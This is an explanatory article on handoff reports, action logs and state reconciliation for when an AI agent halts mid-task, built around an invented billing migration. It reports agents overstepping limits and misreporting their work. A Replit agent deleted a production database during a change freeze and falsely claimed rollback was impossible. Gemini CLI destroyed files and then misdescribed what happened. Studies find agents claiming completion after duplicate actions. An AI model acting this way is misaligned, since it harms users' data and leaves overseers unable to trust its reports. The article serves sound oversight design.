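# Handoff state reports when an AI agent stops and a human takes over

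## What a handoff state report is and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It makes a call, such as reading a database or sending an email, and uses the result to choose the next one. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into real calls, passes the results back, and can keep records that do not depend on the model. When an agent stops before finishing, a person has to continue the work or undo it. That person receives a handoff state report, a document that describes what the agent did, the current situation, what remains to be done, and what nobody may do yet.

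A handoff state report is written for the receiver, the person who takes responsibility for the unfinished work. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) defines task handover as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task. Unlike a manager reading a status update, the receiver has to act, often without having written the original request or watched any of the run. People taking over from another shift can also lack information they need. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, a shift handover with too little detail preceded a fatal explosion.

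A receiver who skips the report and looks only at the systems learns less than one might expect. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through their tasks and found that the files left behind did not show what the agent had tested, what had failed or why it had changed a given file.

### An invented example: 120 customers and a new billing plan

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 120 customers to a new billing plan. For each customer, the agent must create the new subscription, cancel the old one, issue a credit, and send an email, in that order, for a total of 480 steps. Before starting, it pauses the nightly renewal job, which must run again by midnight. At 16:10, the credit call for customer 47 times out, and the agent stops.

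| Customers | Steps confirmed | Outcome unknown | Steps not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 46 | 184 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 to 120 | 0 | 0 | 292 |
| All 120 | 186 | 1 | 293 |

Five of the 73 customers the agent has not touched cannot move until the finance department approves, so 20 of the 293 steps not yet begun are off limits until then.

A side effect is a change the agent made outside its working memory, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent email. Looking up a customer's address is not a side effect. All 186 confirmed steps are side effects, and so is the pause of the renewal job, which is not included in the count of 480. The agent has made at least 187 changes to the company's systems, or 188 if the credit went through.

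The harness logs each intended call and its outcome in the action record. For the credit to customer 47, the record holds an intended call but no reliable result. This is an unknown outcome rather than a failure, because the billing system may have issued the credit even though its reply was lost, or the request may never have arrived. Trying again is safe if both attempts carry the same idempotency key, a unique label that makes the receiving system perform a repeated request only once. Without such a key, customer 47 may get the credit twice.

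The current state is the condition of the affected systems when somebody reads the report. The action record cannot supply all of it, because the record ends at 16:10, and by 17:30 customer 47 may have phoned support and a colleague may have issued the credit by hand. Each statement in the report therefore needs a provenance label, showing whether it comes from the action record, a fresh check of the live system, or the agent's own account. Bishop and colleagues explain why no single source is enough. System records are precise and timestamped but cover only what somebody set them up to capture. The outgoing worker's account adds intent and strategy but suffers from omissions and memory lapses. Applying this to a language model is an extrapolation, because their outgoing workers were people, but a mild one, because a model's summary of its own run can also leave things out.

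An obligation is something that must still happen, either because of the original request or because of what the agent has already changed. Moving the remaining customers is an obligation that comes from the request. Restarting the renewal job is an obligation only because the agent paused it, and it is easier to miss because the person who asked for the migration may never have mentioned that job.

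A blocker is an unmet condition that forbids a particular action until someone resolves it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a blocker with four fields, which are the stop status (*s*), the unresolved prerequisite (*q*), the authority who can resolve it (*o*), and a permissible fallback in the meantime (*f*). For the five customers, the stop status is "do not move", the prerequisite is approval, the authority is finance, and a sensible fallback is to leave them on the old plan and ask finance. The company owes these customers the migration but may not carry it out yet, so a plain to-do list would misdescribe their situation.

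### Resuming and unwinding

The receiver can either resume the half-finished migration, finishing it from the point it has reached without repeating completed side effects, or unwind it, returning the affected systems to an acceptable earlier condition. The report has to support both options because they require different information and the agent cannot know in advance which one the receiver will choose.

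Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the most exact account of resuming. In their example a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice, the payment succeeds, and then a second model takes over before the receipt has gone out. If the second model starts afresh, it pays twice. If it picks another invoice, it overrides a choice that the user has already confirmed. And if it reports success, the receipt never arrives. A valid continuation, which they call σ, has to meet three conditions at once:

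Exec(σ; *s*) ∧ Preserve(σ; *F*) ∧ Complete(σ; *O*)

Here *s* is the live state at the handoff, *F* is the fixed progress, and *O* is the set of open obligations. Fixed progress consists of the choices that someone has accepted (*B*) and the effects that have a trusted receipt (*K*). So σ must be possible to execute from the live state, leave accepted choices and completed effects unchanged, and discharge every open obligation before anyone claims success.

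Most of the billing task fits this scheme. The new plan belongs in *B*, the confirmed changes in *K*, and the remaining migrations in *O*. The credit for customer 47 does not fit. If the receiver files it under *O*, the customer may receive two credits, and filing it under *K* may leave the customer with none. Somebody has to check first. The renewal job is awkward too, because Deng and colleagues count only obligations within the scope of the request. A report written for a person needs the wider meaning, which takes in the agent's own loose ends. (Their receivers were also models, so they did not test how well a person would work from such a list.)

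Unwinding a task requires much more detail about the successful work than resuming it does. Someone who resumes needs only one line saying that customers 1 to 46 are done and should not be repeated. To unwind the work, a person needs each customer's old plan and price, the identifier of the new subscription, and the amount and reference of the credit. Some of this information may be lost during the task. If the billing system deletes a customer's special price on cancellation, the agent must record it before cancelling.

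Unwinding can require new actions, because some effects, such as those of 46 sent emails, can't be reversed. The receiver then needs a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a charge or a second email that corrects the first. Database researchers have built on this idea since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described sagas, long-running transactions that either complete or compensate for the parts already done. Deng and colleagues cite sagas as a forerunner, but their own method only goes forward. When it finds no valid continuation, it returns nothing instead of compensating. A record good enough for their purpose could therefore lack the old prices that a person needs to unwind the changes.

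A receiver can also do both, for example by unwinding customer 47, whose position is unclear, and resuming with the 68 untouched customers who need no approval.

### How the agent stopped, and what it can still write

The account that an agent leaves depends heavily on how its run ended.

A blocked agent is in the best position to report, because the model and the harness both still work even though the agent cannot or may not proceed. It can write a full account and give the reason for the stop. The timeout at 16:10 is an example, if the agent halts because it cannot tell whether the credit went through. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, defines a formal call with which the agent declares that it abstains. The agent gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority,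 and a coordinating program opens an escalation to the right person or group. When one participant hands a shift to another under the same protocol, the handoff carries task summaries, current status, next action, blockers and active policy constraints. This is a good list for resuming the work, but a receiver who wants to undo the agent's work would also need the values from before the agent's changes.

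Some agents keep making the same call without any sign in their output that they are stuck. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a second, smaller agent that watches the first and brings in a person when it detects repetition (such as the same call with the same parameters three times), a task too complex or ambiguous for the agent, or an unusually long run. The person then gets the conversation log, the original request, any partial results, the task's state at the failure, and an explanation of which trigger fired. The design is reasonable, but the evidence for it is very thin. Success rose from 75.78% of 512 runs to 83.56% of 517 monitored runs, but only three runs led to a handoff and only one of those ended well, so handoffs cannot explain the 44 additional successes. The monitored runs also took 0.0638 seconds in total, too little time for a language model or a person to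 respond.

Most agents work under a cap on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), money or time. If the harness reserves part of this budget for the report, an agent that reaches the cap can write nearly as much as one that stopped because it was blocked. If the harness cuts the run off exactly at the cap, the model gets no last turn in which to write it. In a long run, the earliest calls may also have dropped out of the text that the model can still work from. An agent that has made nearly two hundred calls may write fluently about customer 46 but omit the renewal job, which it paused before customer 1.

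Sometimes a person tells the agent to stop. If the order arrives during a tool call, the outcome of that call is unknown. Whether the agent can still write a report depends on what the harness stops. The harness can withdraw the tools but allow the model one more turn of plain text, which adds little overhead and preserves the reasons behind the last few actions. But people often stop an agent because they have seen it do something wrong, and then the receiver has good reason to trust the agent's account less than the action record.

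If a server crash or an operator ends an agent's process without warning, the agent can't write a report. A person or another model can still write one from the log, but it can include only what reached lasting storage before the process ended. For some of KC and Budathoki's handoff notes, software filled fixed fields, such as the changed files and the last validation command, from logs and saved state, and a model completed the other fields from the event history. If the billing agent's process had ended at 16:10, its harness could still list 186 confirmed steps and one unanswered call. The report could include the midnight deadline only if somebody had recorded it when the agent paused the job.

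A sudden stop is the case to design for, because the other kinds of stop can turn into one. A blocked agent, for example, can crash while writing its explanation. A harness that can support a usable report without the model's help will handle every kind of stop, and the model's own account is then a bonus.

### A stopped car and a stopped agent

Engineers of automated cars faced a similar problem earlier and have standard terms for it. SAE International's standard J3016 (2021) defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the automation performs the entire driving task within set conditions, such as freeway traffic jams, while a person remains ready to take over. This person, the fallback-ready user, must be qualified, able to drive, and receptive to a takeover request. A takeover request ("request to intervene" in J3016) is a signal from an automated system that a person must assume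 control. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal.

If the trip cannot or should not continue, the person or the driving system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The person is responsible for this at Level 3, while a Level 4 system must be able to do it alone. J3016 also describes a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path when the user fails to respond for a prolonged time or a failure has disabled the driving system altogether. The harness plays a similar role when the model is no longer available.

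The terminology is changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One amendment to the text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", though the older term is still better known.

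Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) contrasts a car stopped on a wide shoulder, flashers on, with one stopped in a live lane. It proposes separating the stop that a damaged system can achieve from the stop that people should expect of it. A car that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer may only be able to halt in its lane, but it has still failed, because the rest of the vehicle could have reached the shoulder. The billing agent's stop at 16:10, with the renewal job paused, is like the stop in the lane. The agent may have been unable to do more, but its owners could fairly expect it to leave someone responsible for the midnight deadline.

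The comparison with driving fails in two ways. J3016 assumes that a fallback-ready user is available throughout a Level 3 trip, but the person who receives an agent's work may be in a meeting or asleep. That person may also never have seen the task before.

The larger difference is that a passer-by can see the car's condition but not the state of the billing job. Under guidance for the UN rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car should end such a manoeuvre fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. When the billing agent stops, customer 47 has a new subscription, no old one, and perhaps a credit. Another 46 customers are on a plan that 73 others have not joined. These changes are in systems that people may not be watching, and the paused job causes no visible trouble until midnight, when the renewals do not run.

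## Recording side effects so that the record survives the stop

The harness has to record side effects while the agent is still working, because a killed agent leaves no report and a running one may no longer have its earliest calls in view. The model also sees only part of what happens in a run. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness that keeps one append-only log of numbered records, timestamped to the millisecond, and computes what the model sees from that log. Some records, such as the harness's own bookkeeping of calls, never reach the model. Other client software automatically retries a failed request and returns only the final result, so the model can't tell that the request was sent twice.

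Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how wrong an agent's own account can be. Li ran nine recent models through a total of 25,930 simulated episodes of office work, such as charging customers and sending emails, while a hidden ledger recorded what the simulated services actually did. In 90% of the episodes where an agent performed an action twice, it reported the task as completed. Forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, because the basic set-up allowed at most 40 tool calls. The retry probably returned an ordinary success message, which gave the agent no reason to check for a duplicate. The harness's log would at least contain both attempts.

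The harness cannot observe the model's reasons, but it can require the model to add a line of explanation to each call and store that line with the provenance label that marks it as the agent's own account.

### One call, step by step

Customer 46's credit went through normally, in four steps:

1. The harness checks that the agent may issue the credit, writes an entry describing the intended call, and waits until the entry is on lasting storage.
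2. It sends the request with an idempotency key, which it has already put in the entry.
3. The billing system issues the credit and replies with a reference number.
4. The harness adds the outcome to the entry, with the reference number as the receipt, and only then passes the result to the model.

Databases have worked in this order for decades. Under write-ahead logging, a database describes each change in a log on disk before it alters the data. If the power fails halfway, the database reads the log when it restarts, repeats the changes from finished transactions and reverses the rest. This works because the log and the data belong to the same system. The harness, however, writes to its own disk, and the credit is in a billing system that the harness doesn't control. In *L3M*, too, performing the effect and recording its result are separate operations, and a crash between them can leave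 a call that somebody must reconcile or safely repeat.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted this sequence by killing the process or making disk writes fail at chosen points, then compared the harness's log with a separate record of what the target system had done. In one variant, Xu removed the entries for reserved, in-flight and completed calls, along with the check that suppresses repeats. All 170 of the relevant effects then became orphans, meaning changes in the target system with no finished entry in the log. The full version left no orphans. In another comparison, it recovered from all 300 interruptions, while the reduced variant recovered from 200. Because Xu removed several functions together, the experiment does not isolate the value of writing the intent first. The target was a small test database, and the 7,513 trials on each operating system reused 24 constructed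 cases, so the figures don't predict failure rates in a live billing system. They do show the risk to a receiver, who would not know to look for an orphaned credit.

The log is only useful if the agent can't alter it, and an agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit any file on its machine. Xu's full version seals each entry with a cryptographic code that also covers the entry before it. It detected all 89 confirmed alterations, while a variant without the seals detected none. Anyone who holds the sealing key could still forge entries, so the key and the log belong where the agent's tools can't reach them.

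### Idempotency keys and their limits

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company uses keys. In the first version of its API, Stripe saves the reply to the first request with a given key and returns that reply when the request is repeated with the same parameters. If the parameters differ, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe can remove these keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeated request as new. If the invented billing system followed the same rule, a receiver could safely resend customer 47's credit at 17:30, but resending it two days later might issue a second credit. The harness should therefore store each key's expiry time with the key.

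The harness should also choose the key, assigning one to each intended call and attaching it to every attempt. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the agents used keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents using keys inconsistently, which a harness-assigned key would prevent. After delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries duplicated the action. Twice an agent invented a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice.

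Many services don't accept keys. In Li's simulation, which follows common industry conventions, only the billing service and one social network originally accepted them, and an email could go out twice.

The receiver should query the billing system before resending customer 47's credit, because a query changes nothing. Resending the request with its original key would return the original reply if the credit exists, but would issue the credit if the first request never arrived. A receiver who had not yet decided whether to resume or unwind the work would then have partly resumed it by accident.

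### Different stops, same entry

Suppose the agent's process dies at some point during the credit call for customer 47.

| Moment of the stop | What the record contains | Does the credit exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness writes the intent | Nothing | No |
| After the intent, before the call leaves | Intent only | No |
| While the request is in flight | Intent only | Not yet, but it may later |
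| After the credit takes effect, before the harness writes the outcome | Intent only | Yes |
| After the harness writes the outcome | Intent and outcome | Yes |

The three middle rows have identical records but different consequences for the customer. No change to the log could distinguish them, because the missing fact is in the billing system. In the worked example, the harness kept running and could add that the call had timed out, but that barely narrows the possibilities. In Li's simulation, a timeout looked the same whether the service had never run the request, had run it and lost the reply, or was still working on it.

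So someone has to query the billing system. Xu tested a version of the harness that kept its log and its keys but did not check the target after a crash. This version produced no duplicates, but the outcome stayed ambiguous in all 100 known cases where the crash came just after the effect. With the check on, none of the outcomes stayed ambiguous. The median recovery time was 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux.

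A query can also come too early. Li proves this by comparing two situations after a timeout. In one, the request is lost for good. In the other, it is still in flight and will take effect after a delay δ. Until then, every query gives the same answer in both, namely that no credit exists. Any procedure that always finishes the job in the first situation must at some point send the request again, and if δ is long enough, the same procedure sends it again in the second situation and the customer gets two credits. Waiting solves the problem only if someone knows the longest time Δ that a request can stay in flight. With a timeout at *t*₀ and a lag λ before completed changes show up in queries, the query is reliable from

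*t*₀ + Δ + λ

Few services publish Δ. The models in Li's tests mostly queried too soon. The stronger models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the request was still in flight.

When a person checks at 17:30, customer 47's request is 80 minutes old, so an empty query result is much stronger evidence than it was at 16:11, though still not proof. In one of Li's tests, which simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour covered 82% of cases. The receiver can judge how strong the evidence is only if the entry contains the exact time of the call.

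### What an entry contains

For customer 47's credit, a full entry could look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sent 16:09:30, timed out 16:10:00 | Shows how long ago the request left, and the order of events |
| Target | Billing system, account of customer 47 | Says where to look |
| Arguments | Credit of €18.40 for unused days | Says what to look for, and how much to reverse |
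| Idempotency key | A random string, valid for 24 hours | Allows a safe repeat until it expires |
| Authority used | Migration request, agent's billing credential | Shows who permitted the action and with what access |
| Receipt | None | Would prove the effect; its absence marks an unknown outcome |
| Previous value | Balance of €0.00 | Gives the condition to return to |
| Way to reverse | Debit of €18.40 | Names the compensating action |
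| Last moment for reversal | Next invoice, on the 14th | Shows how urgent the decision is |
| Temporary | No | Separates lasting changes from ones the agent meant to reverse |

The receipt should include the service's own identifier for the effect, because later checks depend on it. Deng and colleagues check whether an email arrived by taking the identifier from the live receipt of the send call and using it in the status query.

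The harness has to read the previous value before the call because the call may delete it. This adds a query to every change. The value can still change between the reading and the call, for example if a colleague edits the account, so the reading needs its own timestamp.

An agent's permissions and budget can change during a run. *L3M* logs each change next to the agent's tool calls, so a reader can work out what the agent was allowed to do at each call. This matters when the receiver's permissions differ from the agent's. For example, someone in support may be able to see customer 47's credit but not reverse it.

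In Li's simulation, every tool has a machine-readable description of whether it only reads, whether a repeat is harmless, which query can check its effect, how far that query lags behind, and which action compensates for it. A harness can copy these facts into each entry, so it doesn't need to ask the model how to reverse a credit, for example. Somebody at the company has to write the descriptions first, and an error in one would spread to every entry for that tool.

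Temporary changes need their own flag because they are easy to miss in a log of successes. The call that paused the renewal job succeeded and has a receipt, so its entry looks as finished as the 186 around it. The receiver may never need to reverse the credits, but someone must restart the job before midnight. The harness can mark the pause as temporary, record the restart call and the deadline with it, and treat the entry as open until a matching restart succeeds. A search for open entries at 16:10 would then return only the paused job and customer 47's credit.

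The harness has to flag a temporary change at the time of the call. Calls that pause, lock or disable something are usually temporary, so the harness can flag them by rule. In other cases the call doesn't show that the model plans to change a setting back, so the harness should require the model to declare this before the call goes out.

### Effects that a log of tool calls misses

A tool log contains the requests that passed through the harness and the replies, but some effects happen outside that exchange. A shell command can start a background process and return at once, so the log records a finished command while the process keeps changing files. A scheduled job may first run a day after the call that created it. A new access credential may stay valid for months after the agent has stopped, and anyone who obtains it can make changes unrelated to the original run.

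Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves checkpoints so that a user can return files to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's documentation, these checkpoints cover edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools but miss changes made through shell commands, most edits by subagents (further agents that the main one starts for part of the work), and most edits made by hand or in other sessions. A person who rewinds to a checkpoint may therefore get a mixture of old and new files.

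Even a clean log can undercount side effects. In Li's simulations of networks that deliver a request twice, the agent saw one success message and the harness logged one successful call, but the customer paid twice. This happened in 74% of such episodes with the stronger models, and only a key sent with the first attempt could prevent it.

A harness can close some of these gaps by listing running processes, scheduled jobs and active credentials before the run and again at the stop, then recording the differences. If the harness fails, an operator can make the second list later, though it will then include other people's changes. Subagents should write to the same action record as the main agent, with a note of which agent made each call. Otherwise the receiver may find only an entry for the delegation and a result, with no record of what the subagent did in between.

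### Checkpoints restore the agent

Agent frameworks already save a good deal, mostly so that a program can resume after an interruption, which is usually called durable execution. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for its framework LangGraph. With "exit", LangGraph saves nothing until the run ends, so a crash at customer 47 would leave none of the 187 confirmed changes in the saved state. With "async", it saves each step while the next one runs, with a small risk of losing a save in a crash. With "sync", it finishes saving each step before the next one starts. All three save progress between steps or at the end, whereas write-ahead recording requires an entry before each call.

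When someone resumes the run, LangGraph retrieves the results of completed tasks and runs an unfinished task again. That would send customer 47's credit a second time. To prevent such repeats, LangChain advises developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results. If a developer had put all four of a customer's steps into one task, the second run would also repeat the new subscription and the cancellation. LangGraph can also stop a run by letting the current step finish, then saving the program's state and ending it. When a few seconds' delay is harmless, a person can stop an agent this way without creating an unknown outcome.

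LlamaIndex lets the developer decide when to take a snapshot, but the whole snapshot fails if one value, such as an open connection, can't be encoded. Temporal's LangGraph integration adds durable execution, timeouts and automatic retries to LangGraph agents. Retries need care when a call has side effects. Li did not test Temporal, but found that automatic retries of the kind common in client software reduced the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once, from 72% to 50%.

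The tool trace in *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning an agent to an earlier point, comes closer to an action record. Each entry contains the tool's name, its arguments, the returned value and any error. After a rewind, the system reuses the recorded results for the steps it keeps instead of repeating those calls, so their side effects don't happen twice. This works well for an agent, but a person who wants to undo customer 12's cancellation would also need the old price and the way to restore it, and neither is among those fields.

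A checkpoint is hard to read for a similar reason. It holds messages, variables and a position in a workflow, and an engineer might eventually work out from these that the agent had reached customer 47. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt. If an agent ran the whole migration from one prompt, its only checkpoint would date from before the first customer, and restoring it would undo the agent's file edits but would not restore any subscriptions. The company can keep both kinds of information in one log if the harness writes the extra fields and other software can extract them for the receiver.

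### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that AI systems classed as high-risk technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring by deployers, the organisations that use it. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

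Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

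None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

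An agent that moves customers between billing plans would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the duties apply, a company could meet them without recording what a receiver needs, because Article 12 requires records of events that help people trace and monitor a system but doesn't mention previous values, ways to reverse an action or calls without an outcome. It does give companies a reason to build automatic logging, and they can add those fields to it.

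### How much to keep

The added time and storage are easier to estimate. Xu's full version, which did more than keep a log, handled 3.00 actions per second on Windows, compared with 20.57 for a version with no safeguards. On Linux, it handled 41.94, compared with 318.81. At the Windows speeds, the 481 changes in the whole billing task (480 steps and the pause) would take about 160 seconds instead of 23. The median extra storage was 10,204 bytes per action, or about 5 megabytes for the task. A sevenfold slowdown would be serious for a payment network but matters less for an agent, which usually waits a second or more for the model to choose each call. Long documents and attachments would take far more space, and AWS's *Best practices* for durable execution recommends storing references instead of large contents.

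A record that lets a person unwind the migration also raises a privacy problem, because it contains the prices, balances and email addresses of up to 120 customers, and more people may be able to read it than can open the billing system. Storing only a hash, a short code that software computes from the data, would protect the customers, but the receiver couldn't restore the old values from it. A hash can confirm a suspected price of €24 but can't reveal an unknown one. The old values therefore have to stay readable while somebody may need to restore them. The last moment for reversal suggests when to delete them or replace them with a hash, while the rest of the entry stays for as long as the law requires.

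Secrets should never go into the record. If the agent creates an access credential, the harness can store the credential's identifier, which is enough to revoke it, instead of the secret. Secrets can also appear in arguments and error messages, so the harness has to filter both before recording them. Stripe gives related advice to keep email addresses and other personal identifiers out of idempotency keys. A key such as "credit-" followed by the customer's email address copies personal data into every log that stores the key.

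A company also has to decide what happens when the log fails. If the harness can't write the intent, it can hold back the call, and the agent stops with nothing in doubt. A failure after the call is worse, because the effect may already exist. Xu's harness did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, and when Xu caused writes of that evidence to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For the billing task, leaving actions unresolved is better than carrying on without a log, because each open entry names an account and an amount to look for. The receiver could still have dozens of customers to check by hand, but without a log they would have to search all 120 accounts.

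## Establishing the current state and checking the agent's account of it

The action record ends at 16:10, so someone has to check the current state of the billing migration before anyone resumes it or rolls it back. The harness can do most of this without a language model, because the work consists of queries and comparisons. If the harness has failed, a person can do it by hand from the stored record.

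### The procedure

1. Stop new calls. The harness refuses further calls from the agent and its subagents, and switches off automatic retries.
2. Let calls in flight finish or time out, and record whatever comes back.
3. Query the live systems, using access that can read them but not change them.
4. Compare the answers with the action record.
5. Compare both with the agent's own account.

It is usually safer for the operator to stop the agent from sending new calls, then suspend its credentials once the calls in flight have ended. Revoking the credentials first can cut off a call halfway and create another unknown outcome. If the agent is doing serious damage, the operator should revoke them at once and accept the extra uncertainty.

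The agent's account comes last because it is the easiest source to read and the least reliable. Someone who starts by reading that customers 1 to 46 are finished may check only customer 47.

One slow call doesn't have to delay the report. If nobody has found customer 47's credit by 17:30, the report can go out with the outcome still marked unknown and the time of the latest check noted.

The queries should cover more than the open entries, because an action logged as one success may have happened twice. The harness should query the billing system for every credit issued to the 120 customers since the run began, not just the 46 reference numbers it already holds. According to the record, there should be 47 new subscriptions, 47 cancellations, 46 emails and either 46 or 47 credits. A 48th credit, or two credits on one account, would need an explanation.

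Some systems hold only part of the information needed to answer a question. A mail server's records can show that it sent 46 emails but not whether the customers read them, so the report should include only that the emails were sent.

An agent that still works can run these queries itself, provided the harness stores the raw replies. Only the stored replies count as a fresh check, because the agent's statement that it has checked the billing system is still part of its own account.

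### When the sources disagree

| Finding | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The record has an intent without an outcome, and the effect exists | The reply got lost, or a colleague did the same thing by hand | Match the time, amount and key, then add the system's reference to the record |
| The record has an intent without an outcome, and no effect is visible | The request got lost or is still in flight | Keep it as an unknown outcome and check again later |
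| The record has a confirmed outcome, but the effect is missing | Somebody reversed it, the query lags, or the service accepted the request without carrying it out | Read the target system's own history before anyone repeats the call |
| The live system has a change with no entry in the record | A colleague, a background process or a gap in the log | Find out who made it, and leave it alone until then |
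| The agent claims an action, with no entry and no effect | A false completion claim | Report the action as not done, and recheck similar claims |
| The agent leaves out an action that the other sources confirm | An omission | Add it to the report |
| The agent claims that something is impossible | Missing information or a guess | Test the claim against documentation or the system itself |
| The agent gives a reason or suspicion that no query can confirm | No other source covers it | Keep it, labelled as the agent's account |

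A fresh check is better evidence of the current state than the action record, and the record is better evidence than the agent's account. But the record is often better than a fresh check for establishing who made a change and when, because a balance of €18.40 doesn't show who issued the credit.

A missing effect needs particular care because repeating the action may be wrong. If customer 12's credit has a receipt but is no longer on the account, a colleague may have reversed it after a complaint. Issuing it again would then override that colleague's decision.

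In the billing task, the agent is most likely to leave the paused renewal job out of its account. The harness can detect this omission through a mechanical comparison of its list of open entries with the account.

### A time and a source for every statement

With these comparisons done, each statement about the migration can carry a provenance label and a time:

| Statement | Provenance label | Time |
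|---|---|---|
| Customers 1 to 46 have one credit each | Fresh check of the billing system | 17:28 |
| The harness sent a credit request for customer 47 | Action record | 16:09:30 |
| No credit for customer 47 is visible | Fresh check of the billing system | 17:30 |
| The renewal job is paused | Fresh check of the job scheduler | 17:31 |
| The agent paused the job so that it would not charge customers in mid-move | Agent's own account | 16:10 |

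The time is when somebody or something observed the fact, not when the report was written. A single time at the top of the report would hide two problems. The queries run one after another, so a colleague who edits an account at 17:29 may affect one answer and not the other. Some statements also go out of date faster than others. It will always be true that the harness sent the request at 16:09:30, but the empty query result could be wrong a minute later. A receiver who opens the report at 19:00 should repeat the checks behind any action they are about to take.

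When two sources support the same statement, the label should name both. If they conflict, the report should include both versions until somebody resolves the conflict. If the harness silently drops one, the receiver loses the best clue that something is wrong.

### Two losses in July 2025, and one a year later

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building with it, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent had deleted production data.

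The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin, who posted on 19 July that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which is hard to reconcile with a working rollback feature, but Lemkin's post was written closer to the event.

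Documentation could have raised doubts about the agent's claim. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback as covering both database changes and the agent's conversation. Because the rollback also reverts the conversation, a receiver should copy it elsewhere first. Falsely claiming that recovery is impossible can do as much harm as falsely claiming success, since the receiver may give up on data that could be restored.

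The Register also reports Lemkin's complaints that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Counting records would not detect fake data, so the checker has to compare some of the contents with values from before the run.

The other loss involved Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Slashdot, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Gupta's analysis, given in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, was that the Windows move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

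The renames themselves worked, so a log of those commands could have looked like a series of successes. Listing the folder's contents after the first command would have exposed the error before any file moved.

An agent can admit fault and still be wrong about what it did. When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent wrote a long apology. *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) quotes it as saying that its commands "have sent your files to an unknown location". If Gupta's analysis is right, that location never existed, and a receiver who believed the apology would have searched the disk for it when a backup was more likely to help.

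In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), most of the cases involved Codex, the company's coding agent, running with full access and without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can reach. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the home folder by mistake. In such a case, an agent could report that it had removed a temporary directory, and the human would discover the loss only by checking the disk. The action record would be more useful if it included the actual folder path as well as the variable's name.

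### How often agents claim work they have not done

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports from a model's internal activity, defines the problem with two values. For a task *x*, a run τ and a final report *R*, φ_exec(*x*, τ) is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise. φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is faithful when

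φ_exec(*x*, τ) = φ_report(*x*, *R*)

and it overstates the work when φ_report is 1 and φ_exec is 0. The reverse error also matters to a receiver. If the agent issued a credit but its account leaves it out, the receiver may issue it again. A handoff needs this test for each step, because nobody disputes that the billing task as a whole is unfinished.

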